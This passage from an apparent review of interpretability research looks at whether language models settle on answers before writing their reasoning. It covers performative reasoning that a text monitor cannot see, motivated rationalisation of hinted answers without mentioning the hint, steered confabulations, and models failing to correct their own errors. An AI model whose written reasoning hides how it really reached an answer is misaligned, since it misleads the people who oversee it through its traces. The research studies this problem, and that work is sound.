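The confabulations are the most informative cases because a model whose reasoning had broken down would be unlikely to produce a false premise that supports the steered answer. The non-entailment cases are harder to interpret because the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the steering may have directly made the model write "yes" or "no". Stopping the steering just before the final answer would test this.

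What w represents is also uncertain. When Cox and colleagues converted the directions into words, the results included general concepts such as "impossible" and "unacceptable". Pushing a model away from "impossible" might change what its hidden states encode about Messi as well as its answer about the sentence, in which case the model would be reasoning from a corrupted fact.

The results may also not apply to models trained to reason at length. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did.

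### Easy and hard questions in large reasoning models

*Reasoning Theater* looks for early answers in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers tried three ways of predicting the final answer from each prefix of a trace. The first was a probe that pooled the hidden states of all the tokens so far, giving more weight to the informative ones. The second was forced answering, in which they cut the trace off and made the model choose an option immediately. The third was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prefix and identified which answer, if any, the text had indicated.

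If the first two methods find the answer well before the monitor does, the text doesn't show how far the model has got. The researchers call such reasoning performative. They measured it by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rises over a trace. If the probe's accuracy rose from 0.8 to 1 while the monitor's rose from 0.2 to 1, the slopes would differ by 0.6. A difference near zero means the answer becomes readable in the hidden states and the text at about the same rate.

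| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains harder, graduate-level science questions that take several steps. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning kept pace with its hidden states on GPQA-Diamond but lagged far behind them on MMLU-Redux. The difference between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B. Difficulty also depends on the model. On MMLU-Redux, the probe started near chance for the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and found the answer earliest for the full-size model.

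When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe gave over 90% to the same option from the start. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched answers. Reasoning can therefore still change an answer that the probe strongly favoured early on.

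In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations occurred 0.020 times per step in these traces and 0.045 times per step in the others. This roughly twofold difference supports a weaker claim than the researchers' summary that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts.

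A probe can also find an option in the hidden states because the model is about to mention it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on artificial logic problems. They stopped Qwen3.5-4B just before it first named a wrong option and trained two probes on the same hidden states. In 97% of cases, one probe identified the option the model was about to name. The other identified the final answer in only 22% of cases, close to the 19% expected from guessing.

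On MMLU questions, with a different model (Qwen3-8B) and a different probe, the final answer was instead easier to read than the next option the model would mention. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the probe for the final answer was 40 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter. Upcoming mentions therefore probably don't explain every answer that can be read early on recall questions. Han and colleagues caution that a readable answer doesn't show when a model committed to it, and they could not establish why the two experiments differed.

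### When a hint changes the answer

Researchers can use a hint to plant an early answer and see how the reasoning changes. For example, they could add "The caretaker makes it 450 dollars" to the question about the chairs. If the model answers 510 without the hint and 450 with it, the hint changed the answer, even if the reasoning shows only arithmetic.

*Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* (2025) used this method with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMLU. It focused on cases where the model switched to the hinted option without mentioning the hint. Probes on hidden states from early in the reasoning could predict whether the model would follow the hint, and probes on hidden states from the end could predict whether it would have answered differently without the hint.

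In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) extended the approach to three other models and four sets of questions. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, aligned if it chose that option with or without the hint, and resistant if it kept its own different answer. Before the model had written a word, probes predicted which responses would be motivated with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. These early probes distinguished motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole trace. Probes at the end of the reasoning did better.

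The hints came as an expert's opinion, a tag in the prompt's metadata, or an answer placed in the model's own turn. The last kind changed the most answers. It is also the least clear example of a hidden choice, because the answer is already in the text and the model has to explain what appear to be its own words.

When Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with an expert's hint, a probe at layer 20 recovered the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning and 95% near the end. In between, accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. So the hidden states in the middle of a trace do not necessarily carry the hinted option in a form that a probe can read, although attention can still retrieve it from earlier tokens. The probe also recovered the hinted option when the model did not follow the hint, so recovering an option does not show that the model chose it.

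Models forced to answer before they finish reasoning show a similar contrast between hinted and ordinary questions. In *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026), models given a hint often gave their final answer from the start, while those without one often stayed uncertain until later.

### Arithmetic that models work out as they write

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that models doing arithmetic choose their answers before writing the reasoning. In a typical problem, A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and the model has to find A. It copies the equations, writes B = 5, substitutes the 5 and gets A = 6. The models solved nearly all of these problems. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at every token and layer, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing.

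A takes two steps to calculate, and B takes one. Before Qwen2.5-7B started to write, the best probe was right 18% of the time for A and about 50% for B. During the reasoning, the best probes for both were right more than 97% of the time. In all nine models tested on this type of problem, early accuracy was at most 26% for A and 67% for B.

An earlier version of the work, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), reached a different conclusion about B. Its probes could identify B 99.7% of the time before the reasoning began, and Kudo and colleagues inferred that models solve one-step problems in advance. The later version used different sums in the training and test problems, so a probe trained on 2 + 3 was never tested on 2 + 3. Without that separation, a probe can memorise which numbers go with which result and do the addition itself. Accuracy most likely dropped to 50% because the later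 version prevented this.

Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching to find out which hidden states the final answer depends on. They held the written steps fixed and pasted in hidden states from a problem with a different answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the final answer often changed when the pasted states belonged to recent reasoning steps, but hardly ever when they belonged to the question.

The earlier version tested whether the final answer followed the question or the written steps. The researchers pasted new hidden states for B into the question. The final answer always matched the pasted states when the model wrote its own reasoning, but always matched the original reasoning when the model had to keep it. Information from the question thus reached the answer through the written steps.

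Kudo and colleagues point out that most of Cox and colleagues' questions can be answered from general knowledge, without any reasoning. The probe performed poorly on logical deduction, where general knowledge is not enough. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A model can settle on an answer early if it can recall it or take it from a hint, but when the answer depends on intermediate results, the model usually has to work those out first, as it writes. The results on sport and GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on hard questions show that these two cases are not sharply separated.

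The chair bill requires adding before multiplying, so it belongs with the arithmetic problems. A model would probably not have 450 ready before it began to write, unless the question suggested that figure.

### Whether the model represents the supporting steps as false

A model that has settled on an answer can still support it with true statements. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) notes that rationalisation makes reasoning unsound only if the model inserts spurious steps, which it need not do. *Reasoning Theater* describes reasoning models' traces as usually on-topic and "not blatantly false", and the performative traces it examines are mostly superfluous. Mirtaheri and Belkin classified responses by their answers alone and used hints for every option, including the right one. In some of the responses they classified as motivated, the model may therefore have switched from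 a wrong answer to the right one without writing anything false.

A model may represent its early answer as right even when it is wrong. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that measures of commitment track the answer a model will give, whether or not it is true. Han and colleagues trained a probe to read the model's final answer. On 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. A probe trained to find the correct answer might have identified it more often, but these results give no sign that the model was arguing for an answer it represented as wrong.

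The steered confabulations contain false steps that support a chosen answer. The unsteered model could state the truth about Messi, so the false premise was not due to ignorance. We don't know whether the hidden states still encoded the premise as false during steering. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites circuit analyses of a closed model that produced post-hoc justifications for hinted answers. These analyses suggest that an early answer can shape the reasoning, but they don't show that the model represents that reasoning as false.

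In the arithmetic experiments, when Llama-3.2-3B wrote a wrong value for B, the probe had often found the correct value at an earlier token. The hidden states could therefore contain the right number before the model wrote a wrong one, as in Sun and colleagues' work on addition. But there is no evidence that an answer chosen in advance caused these mistakes, and Kudo and colleagues do not know what did.

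None of these experiments shows an early answer causing a step that the model represents as false while writing it. To show that in the chair bill, researchers would have to find 450 in the hidden states at the end of the question and 85 at the equals sign, just before the model writes 75. They would then have to remove the 450 and see whether the model writes 85 instead. If they found the 450 but not the 85, the model might be wrong about the sum as well as the bill.

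## When the correct result is computed but the check does not use it

A transformer can compute the correct number in one part of the network while another part checks the written number without using that result. A false step could then go uncorrected even if the model has no tendency to stay consistent with its earlier text, because no part of the network has compared the two numbers.

### Why a late result can't reach an earlier layer

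The layers run in a fixed order for each token. Attention in layer L at token t reads what the layer below has produced at that token and at earlier ones:

layer L at token t reads h(L − 1, s), for all s ≤ t

A result that first appears in the output of layer 22 can reach layers 23 and above at later tokens, but not layers 1 to 22. *T^2MLR* (2026) describes two ways around this limit. The model can recompute the result at the later token, or it can write the result down, since a written token enters the network at layer 1. Writing passes on only the chosen token, not the rest of the information in the hidden state.

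Suppose the late layers favour 85 at the equals sign in the chair bill, but the software samples 75. The model then processes "75" from layer 1 upwards. Its early and middle layers can read 48 and 37, but not the 85 that appeared in the late layers one token earlier. Only the last few layers can read that 85, which leaves little depth to compare the two results and act on the difference.

There is some evidence that results do arrive too late in this way. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) collected similar questions where models got each fact right separately but failed to combine them. The researchers copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token and let the model continue. In up to 66% of the failures,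 at least one such "back-patch" produced the right answer.

The 66% is a best case, because a failure counted as fixable if any choice of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has about 500 choices. The timing evidence is mixed. On average, the first fact became readable at a later layer in failures than in successes for four of the six models, but slightly earlier for the other two.

### Jane's sixteen apples

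*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar mismatch in how models check arithmetic. Each prompt gives a short addition problem, a solution, and the start of a verdict, which the model completes with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". One solution reads "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

The researchers paired every faulty solution with an error-free one. A model earned a point only if it judged both solutions in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

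| Faulty solution | Do the two totals agree? | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples. | No | 60.5% |
| 5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples. | No | 59.0% |
| 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples. | Yes | 12.4% |

Repeating the error made it much harder to detect. The score fell below the guessing rate because the model tended to call these solutions valid. Qwen2.5-1.5B was the weakest of the four models. The other three judged 86% to 99% of pairs correctly when the error appeared in only one place, but they also had great difficulty with repeated errors.

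The models could do the sums. When they had to complete the equation themselves, all four gave the right total every time.

### How the researchers found the check

To find out how the models reach a verdict, Bertolazzi and colleagues searched for a circuit, a small set of connections inside the network that is enough to produce the behaviour. These connections, called edges, link components such as attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head reads from earlier tokens in its own pattern.

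Activation patching could measure how much each edge changes the verdict, but testing every edge separately would take too many runs. Edge attribution patching estimates the change from a slope instead:

change in P ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂P/∂a

Here a is what the edge carries in one run, a′ is what it carries in the paired run, and P is the gap between the scores for "invalid" and "valid". If a is a single number that rises by 0.2, and P rises by 3 for each unit of a, the estimated change in P is 0.6. The method needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates all the slopes at once. The estimate is less accurate when the slope changes between a and a′.

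For each of eight sentence templates, the researchers ranked the edges on 5,000 pairs of prompts. They used another 1,000 pairs to find the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reproduced the full model's preference to within 1%. This took between 100 and 900 edges, which is less than 0.1% of the total.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the circuit for one kind of single error shared 49 of its 53 edges with the larger circuit for the other kind. Those 49 edges alone reproduced about 80% of the model's preference on either kind of error, so the model seems to use largely the same check for both. Most of the smaller circuit's edges were in the middle layers, at the tokens for Jane's final number of apples.

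### What consistency heads compare

Qwen2.5 splits 16 into the tokens "1" and "6". All the totals in the experiment lie between 10 and 19, so only the second digit can be wrong. One head in layer 12 connects each digit in the number of Jane's apples with the corresponding digit of the sum. Its attention between the second digits is strong when they are the same and weak when they differ. Bertolazzi and colleagues found several such heads in every model and call them consistency heads.

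When 16 appears in both places, the head responds much as it does when 13 appears in both. It compares the two written totals with each other, not with 5 + 8. The chair bill could pass such a check too, because the 75 in "48 + 37 = 75" matches the 75 in "75 × 6".

To test whether these heads control the verdict, the researchers ran the model on solutions with a repeated error and replaced the outputs of six consistency heads with their outputs on a solution in which only the sum was wrong. This changed the model's verdicts. For comparison, the researchers also patched six heads chosen at random.

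The test shows that the consistency heads influence the verdict, but not that the model recognised that the sum was false. The replacement states came from a solution whose totals disagreed, so the model probably rejected "5 + 8 = 16" because of a mismatch that wasn't in the text.

### Giving the check the right total

The order of the layers could explain why the check does not use the correct sum. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe could read that sum from the residual stream only in the higher layers, after the middle layers where the consistency heads operate. This fits the results of Sun and colleagues, whose error detectors for word problems stayed near chance until about layer 15 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B.

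Bertolazzi and colleagues then made the result computed in the late layers available to the early ones. They took the hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. After "5 + 8 = 1", the model has to predict the next digit, so the layer-22 state probably encodes a 3. Adding it one token later would put that 3 alongside the incorrect 6 before the middle layers make any comparison.

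Detection of repeated errors improved by about 81%. The researchers presumably mean percentage points, since they describe this as effectively closing the gap. That would take Qwen2.5-1.5B from 12% to about 93%. The score for solutions with an error only in the sum did not fall markedly, and the other models showed a similar trend.

This result is the best evidence for the timing explanation. The model could use the correct total without further training once it was available in an earlier layer. If the later layers had lacked a way to turn a wrong total into the verdict "invalid", making the correct total available earlier should not have helped.

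A more general form of the same idea has had much smaller effects. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) takes what the deeper layers have added and feeds it into an earlier layer, so that the model can process the same tokens again. This raised average reasoning accuracy across five models by 2.1 to 2.3 percentage points. Results computed too late to be used may therefore account for only a small part of reasoning failures in general, although this method, unlike Bertolazzi and colleagues' intervention, doesn't target a particular check.

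The experiment covers only the addition of two single-digit numbers, and its largest model has 3.8 billion parameters. Edge attribution patching can also miss parts of a circuit. The models judged a finished solution in a single word, whereas a model writing its own reasoning can use many tokens to recalculate a step.

### Sign errors in larger models

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026), a study of natural errors in larger models, also finds that important parts of a calculation happen late. It examines mathematical solutions in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign. In one, Qwen2.5-72B wrote a minus where a determinant needed a plus, did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, and answered 323 instead of 83.

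The researchers replayed 3,253 correct and incorrect solutions by five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. At the token before the sign, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to the hidden state at an earlier layer:

scores at layer L = U · h(L, t)

The method first rescales h, as the model does before its real output, and then shows which sign the model would write if it stopped at that layer. Among errors where the wrong sign had a clear lead at the end, that lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70% to 100% of cases across the models and two types of problem. Most correct signs followed the same pattern.

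At that token, a check in the middle layers would come before the model had settled on the sign. But the logit lens can miss information that isn't yet in the form used for output. Biran and colleagues used another method to find names in early layers that the logit lens had missed, so the hidden states may contain information about the sign earlier than these results suggest.

Qwen2.5-72B has something like a correction near the end of its 80 layers. Layers 75 and 78 push towards a minus whichever sign the model then writes. Layer 77 pushes towards a plus, most strongly when the model then writes a plus. Agarwal and colleagues call layer 77 a rescue layer and attribute the model's errors to the push towards a minus going unopposed.

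In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting the direction for a minus sign changed 21 of 26 wrongly written minus signs in integration problems, but it also changed all 24 correct ones. The direction therefore encodes a minus sign whether or not the sign is correct. No direction was found that marks a sign as wrong.

In Phi-4, the same intervention changed only 6 of 173 wrong minus signs in determinants, although Phi-4 settles on the sign just as late. Knowing the layer at which a model settles on a token therefore does not show that an intervention there will work. Agarwal and colleagues also did not look for consistency heads or test what happens after the model writes the sign, so it is still unknown whether larger models check arithmetic the way Bertolazzi and colleagues describe.

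### When later layers reverse a correct prediction

In the apple problems, the model computes the right total too late for the check to use it. Conversely, a model's middle layers can produce a correct prediction that later layers override.

In an early example, *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. When the examples had wrong labels, accuracy at first rose through the layers much as it did with correct labels. The two accuracies then diverged at what the paper calls a critical layer, around layer 13 or 14 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

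| GPT-J accuracy | Wrong labels in the examples | Correct labels in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37% | 66% |
| Without anything after layer 16 | 48% | 64% |
| Without attention heads after layer 16 | 48% | 64% |
| Without the other components after layer 16 | 38% | 66% |

When the examples in the prompt had wrong labels, late attention heads caused most of GPT-J's loss in accuracy. Some of these heads attended to the labels of similar earlier examples and copied those labels. Removing five such heads closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between prompts with wrong labels and prompts with correct ones across 14 data sets. In GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers raised accuracy with wrong labels by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

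A model that copies the labels is arguably doing the task the examples demonstrate. Even so, the experiment shows how consistency pressure can act inside the network. Late attention heads copy the wrong pattern from the earlier text into the prediction, which is more often right without them.

Later layers might also override a correct answer when there is no earlier mistake to copy. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word (*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, 2026). The correct count was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than guessing. Yet probes at the end of the word recovered the right count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered "1", and its last layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30%.

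Datta and colleagues conclude that the last layers suppress a correct answer the model has already computed, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. A probe trained to count one letter can succeed if the hidden state contains the word's spelling, even if the model hasn't counted anything. The probe's accuracy also fell below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer. They measured suppression as the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one, using only questions the model got wrong. On those questions, the difference has to be positive by the last layer, even if the correct answer was never the more probable of the two in earlier layers.

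Other models seem to determine their output before the late layers. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) studies routine task requests that contain a false claim. When a model carried out the task without correcting the claim, its early layers attended less to the false words than when it corrected the claim, and its middle layers moved towards compliance. Later layers attended more than twice as much to the false words, but the model still complied.

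Some wrong answers form even earlier. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) looks at 73 sound clips that a model described correctly from the audio but got wrong when it had only a caption. About 59% of the wrong answers had formed within the first fifth of the network's depth, and the model did not revise them. Late override of a correct answer can therefore explain some wrong answers, but not all.

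### Logical validity

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. *When Decodability Is Not Enough* (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, 2026), cited in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), examines how language models represent validity and how their behaviour can fail to match that representation.

In the apple problems, the probe finds the correct total, but the model still has to compare it with the written total. With logical validity, the probe looks for the very verdict the model is supposed to give. If a probe can detect validity, and not just some surface feature of the arguments, while the model still judges wrongly, the model must be failing to turn the verdict it represents into its answer.

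Some models judge validity fairly well. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) tested ten models on classifying arguments as valid or invalid. Without written reasoning, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were right 81% to 91% of the time. The plausibility of the content influenced all ten models to some extent, so a model can misjudge an argument because it responds to plausibility instead of validity. With step-by-step reasoning, this influence shrank and every model exceeded 89% accuracy.

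### What this explains that consistency pressure does not

Consistency pressure explains why a model continues from "75" to 450. It fits the apple problems less well, because there the model only has to judge a solution and can write "invalid". When Bertolazzi and colleagues added the layer-22 state to layer 1, the model detected far more of the errors, even though the text still had 16 in both places. Missing information explains this improvement better than the idea that seeing 16 twice makes it more convincing.

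The two mechanisms also differ in what the model represents. Under consistency pressure, the hidden states could contain a clear signal that the step is wrong, but the written text outweighs it. If the check comes too early, they may contain both 13 and 16 but nothing that marks them as conflicting. Sun and colleagues' digit-comparing detector makes that comparison outside the model. When it flags an error, it shows that the model has the information needed to recognise the error, but the model may never make the comparison itself.

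Timing would also help explain why a model can reject 48 + 37 = 75 in a new conversation. If it writes out the sum again and gets 85, the 85 becomes part of the text, and every layer can then compare it with 75. Experimenters could distinguish timing from consistency pressure by leaving the false 75 in the text and inserting the correct sum just before the model gives its verdict. If the check failed only because it lacked the correct total, it should now succeed, even though the 75 would still exert consistency pressure.

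Neither the timing of the check nor its reliance on matching numbers explains why the model wrote 75. The timing explanation also applies only if the model can calculate the right result. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose sums that their models always got right, but Sun and colleagues' model corrected at most 12% of its own flagged errors when it recalculated them. A missing comparison can't explain why Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B still did worse after writing that a draft was wrong. Consistency pressure remains the better explanation there, because the verdict was already in the text, where every layer could use it.

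## Why models correct other people's errors but not their own

Many models point out that 48 + 37 is not 75 when a user sends the chair calculation and asks for the bill. They more often leave the error uncorrected when the same line appears in their own turn, a difference called the self-correction blind spot.

### Reviewing without outside help

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could improve their answers by reviewing them. The models answered a question, looked for problems in the answer, and answered again, without being told whether the first answer was right.

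| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama-2 (70B), GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per dataset, so its drop in accuracy on GSM8K amounts to 13 problems. GPT-3.5 kept its answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

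Earlier studies found gains from self-review because the researchers stopped the process as soon as the answer was correct. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3% on GSM8K. The rule protected every correct answer from further changes, which the model could not do on its own.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested error finding and error correction separately. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written on five tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best model, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none in 52.9% of cases. Non-expert human annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly on the four tasks they labelled.

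To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake once it was located, Tyen and colleagues cut the model's traces just before the mistake, sampled up to eight new versions of the step until one differed from the original, and let the model continue. This turned 18% to 44% of the wrong answers into right ones, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when they cut at a random step. They conclude that the bottleneck is finding the mistake. However, their method deletes the false step and blocks the model from repeating it. The result shows that a model often does better once the mistake is gone, but correcting a mistake that is still in the text is harder.

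*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still had trouble locating the first wrong step in a student's solution, even with a reference solution. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a survey that found no successful self-correction from prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. The larger change came from reasoning models, which developers train to reconsider their steps as they write.

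A model that misses its own mistake may be unable to recognise it or may not have checked for it. Tsui's benchmark, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, is designed to distinguish between these two explanations.

### The same error in two places

Tsui places an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, lets the model continue, and records how often it reaches the right final answer. Tsui measures the blind spot as the share of this success that disappears when the error stands in the model's turn:

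blind spot = 1 − P(right | error in model's turn) / P(right | error in user's turn)

Llama-3.1-8B, for example, recovered from 65.2% of the errors in school word problems when they came from the user, but from 1.9% when they appeared in its own turn. Its blind spot on these problems is therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%. A value of zero means the position of the error makes no difference, and a negative value means the model recovers more often from errors in its own turn. If a model never recovers from the user's errors, Tsui sets the value to zero.

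The benchmark has three data sets. One has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. In another, GPT-4.1 added a mistake to each of 1,313 solutions to GSM8K problems. The last has 448 harder mathematics solutions with real mistakes by another language model. The table gives average success rates for 14 open models that were not trained in long reasoning. Its last column shows the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

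| Data set | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the models and data sets. Models varied widely, especially on the trivial questions, where Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn and Qwen3-14B from 0.4%. On logic and object-tracking problems from Tyen and colleagues' collection, the blind spot averaged 62.8% across four of the models. Two closed models from Anthropic also had blind spots, averaging 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

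Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of trivial errors in the user's turn but only 42.7% in its own. It did better on word problems in its own turn, correcting 65.5% of those errors. A likely reason is that "The answer is 3" looks like a finished reply, so the most probable next step is to stop. When the user writes the same sentence, the model has to produce a reply and can reason again. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who appears to have made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

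Tsui grades only the final answer, so the benchmark shows that models can solve most of these problems after seeing a user's error, but not that they recognised the error.

### Steering towards the user's turn

Because the two versions of each problem contain the same error, Tsui could look for what the change of speaker does inside the model. At the last token of the error, the hidden state is h(own) when the error is in the model's turn and h(user) when it is in the user's. The average difference over N problems gives a direction:

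d = (1/N) Σ [h(own) − h(user)]

Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. To test whether it affects correction, Tsui left the error in the model's turn and subtracted a multiple of d from the hidden state at that one token, in layer 13. The table shows the results of subtracting 3d and of subtracting a random vector of the same size.

| Model and data set | Own turn, no steering | Steered along d | Steered at random | User's turn |
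|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivial | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, word problems | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harder maths | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivial | 55.9% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, word problems | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harder maths | 14.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% | 57.6% |

Steering along d clearly beat the random direction in every row except Qwen on trivial questions. Tsui calculated d from the word problems alone, so the gains on the other two data sets show that it isn't specific to one kind of error. But steering closed only part of the gap between the model's own turn and the user's turn, ranging from about 15% for Qwen to about 71% for Llama, both on harder maths. Stronger steering raised Qwen's success on word problems to 60.8% but reduced Llama's on trivial questions to 27.3%.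 At that strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if its earlier text were a message to answer.

This is causal evidence that, in these two models, information about whose turn it is affects whether an error leads to a correction. Both versions contain the same false statement, so subtracting one from the other should largely cancel any information that the statement is false. That leaves d with information about whose turn it is, rather than an error signal.

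### What "Wait" adds

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% with no further training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The effect could have come from the same change inside the model, with "Wait" making the earlier text look like somebody else's. Tsui tested this by measuring how far "Wait" moves the hidden states along d. If s is the change it produces, the movement in units of d is

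α = (s · d) / (d · d)

"Wait" barely moves the hidden states along the role direction at layer 13, yet it restores most of the lost ability. The average shifts were −0.09 for Llama and −0.01 for Qwen, compared with an α of −3 in the steering table. Tsui infers that "Wait" works through a nearly separate pathway, perhaps because it often comes before a reconsideration in training text. The measurement covers one layer in two small models, so the two pathways could still meet later in the network.

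Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so reconsidering looks more useful there than it would be in ordinary use. A model that reconsidered everything would do no worse on this benchmark, whereas Huang and colleagues' models often abandoned right answers when told to review them. The 89.3% figure shows that a one-word prompt can start a correction, but not that the model can detect when one is needed.

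### Training on corrections

Tsui suspected that models rarely correct themselves because their training data contains few examples of self-correction. In five ordinary collections of training conversations, the median example contained none of the words that tend to introduce a correction. In two collections of reasoning models' traces, the median example contained 30 and 170 of them. These counts exaggerate the difference because they include common words such as "but" and because the reasoning traces are much longer.

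Tsui found better evidence by training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short traces from a reasoning data set, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably didn't improve by learning to solve the test problems.

On the word problems, the model's success rate at correcting errors in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while its rate for the user's errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. That fall makes the remaining blind spot look smaller, because it is calculated relative to success on the user's errors. Measured against the original 65.2%, it would be 44% instead of the reported 35%, so most of the improvement is still real.

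Reasoning models, which have had much more training of this kind, had little or no blind spot. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the blind spot was −3% on word problems and −5% on the harder mathematics problems. Qwen3 models still had the blind spot when their long reasoning was switched off, even though they use the same weights in both modes.

Reasoning models can have a small blind spot and still leave their mistakes uncorrected in their written reasoning. The DeepSeek-R1 models in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* mostly reached the right answer while leaving the injected error in place. In the same tests, Qwen3-4B recovered within its written reasoning in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on a harder set. Models with similar final-answer scores can therefore differ greatly in how often their written reasoning shows the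 recovery.

### Moving the claim to another speaker

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, the closest follow-up to Tsui's work, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) scored whether a model openly corrected an error, instead of scoring its final answer. They inserted a false claim such as "5 × 16 = 96" into the model's own thoughts and kept 30 problems per test on which the model failed to correct it. They then told the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a calculator's output, or an entry in the system's memory.

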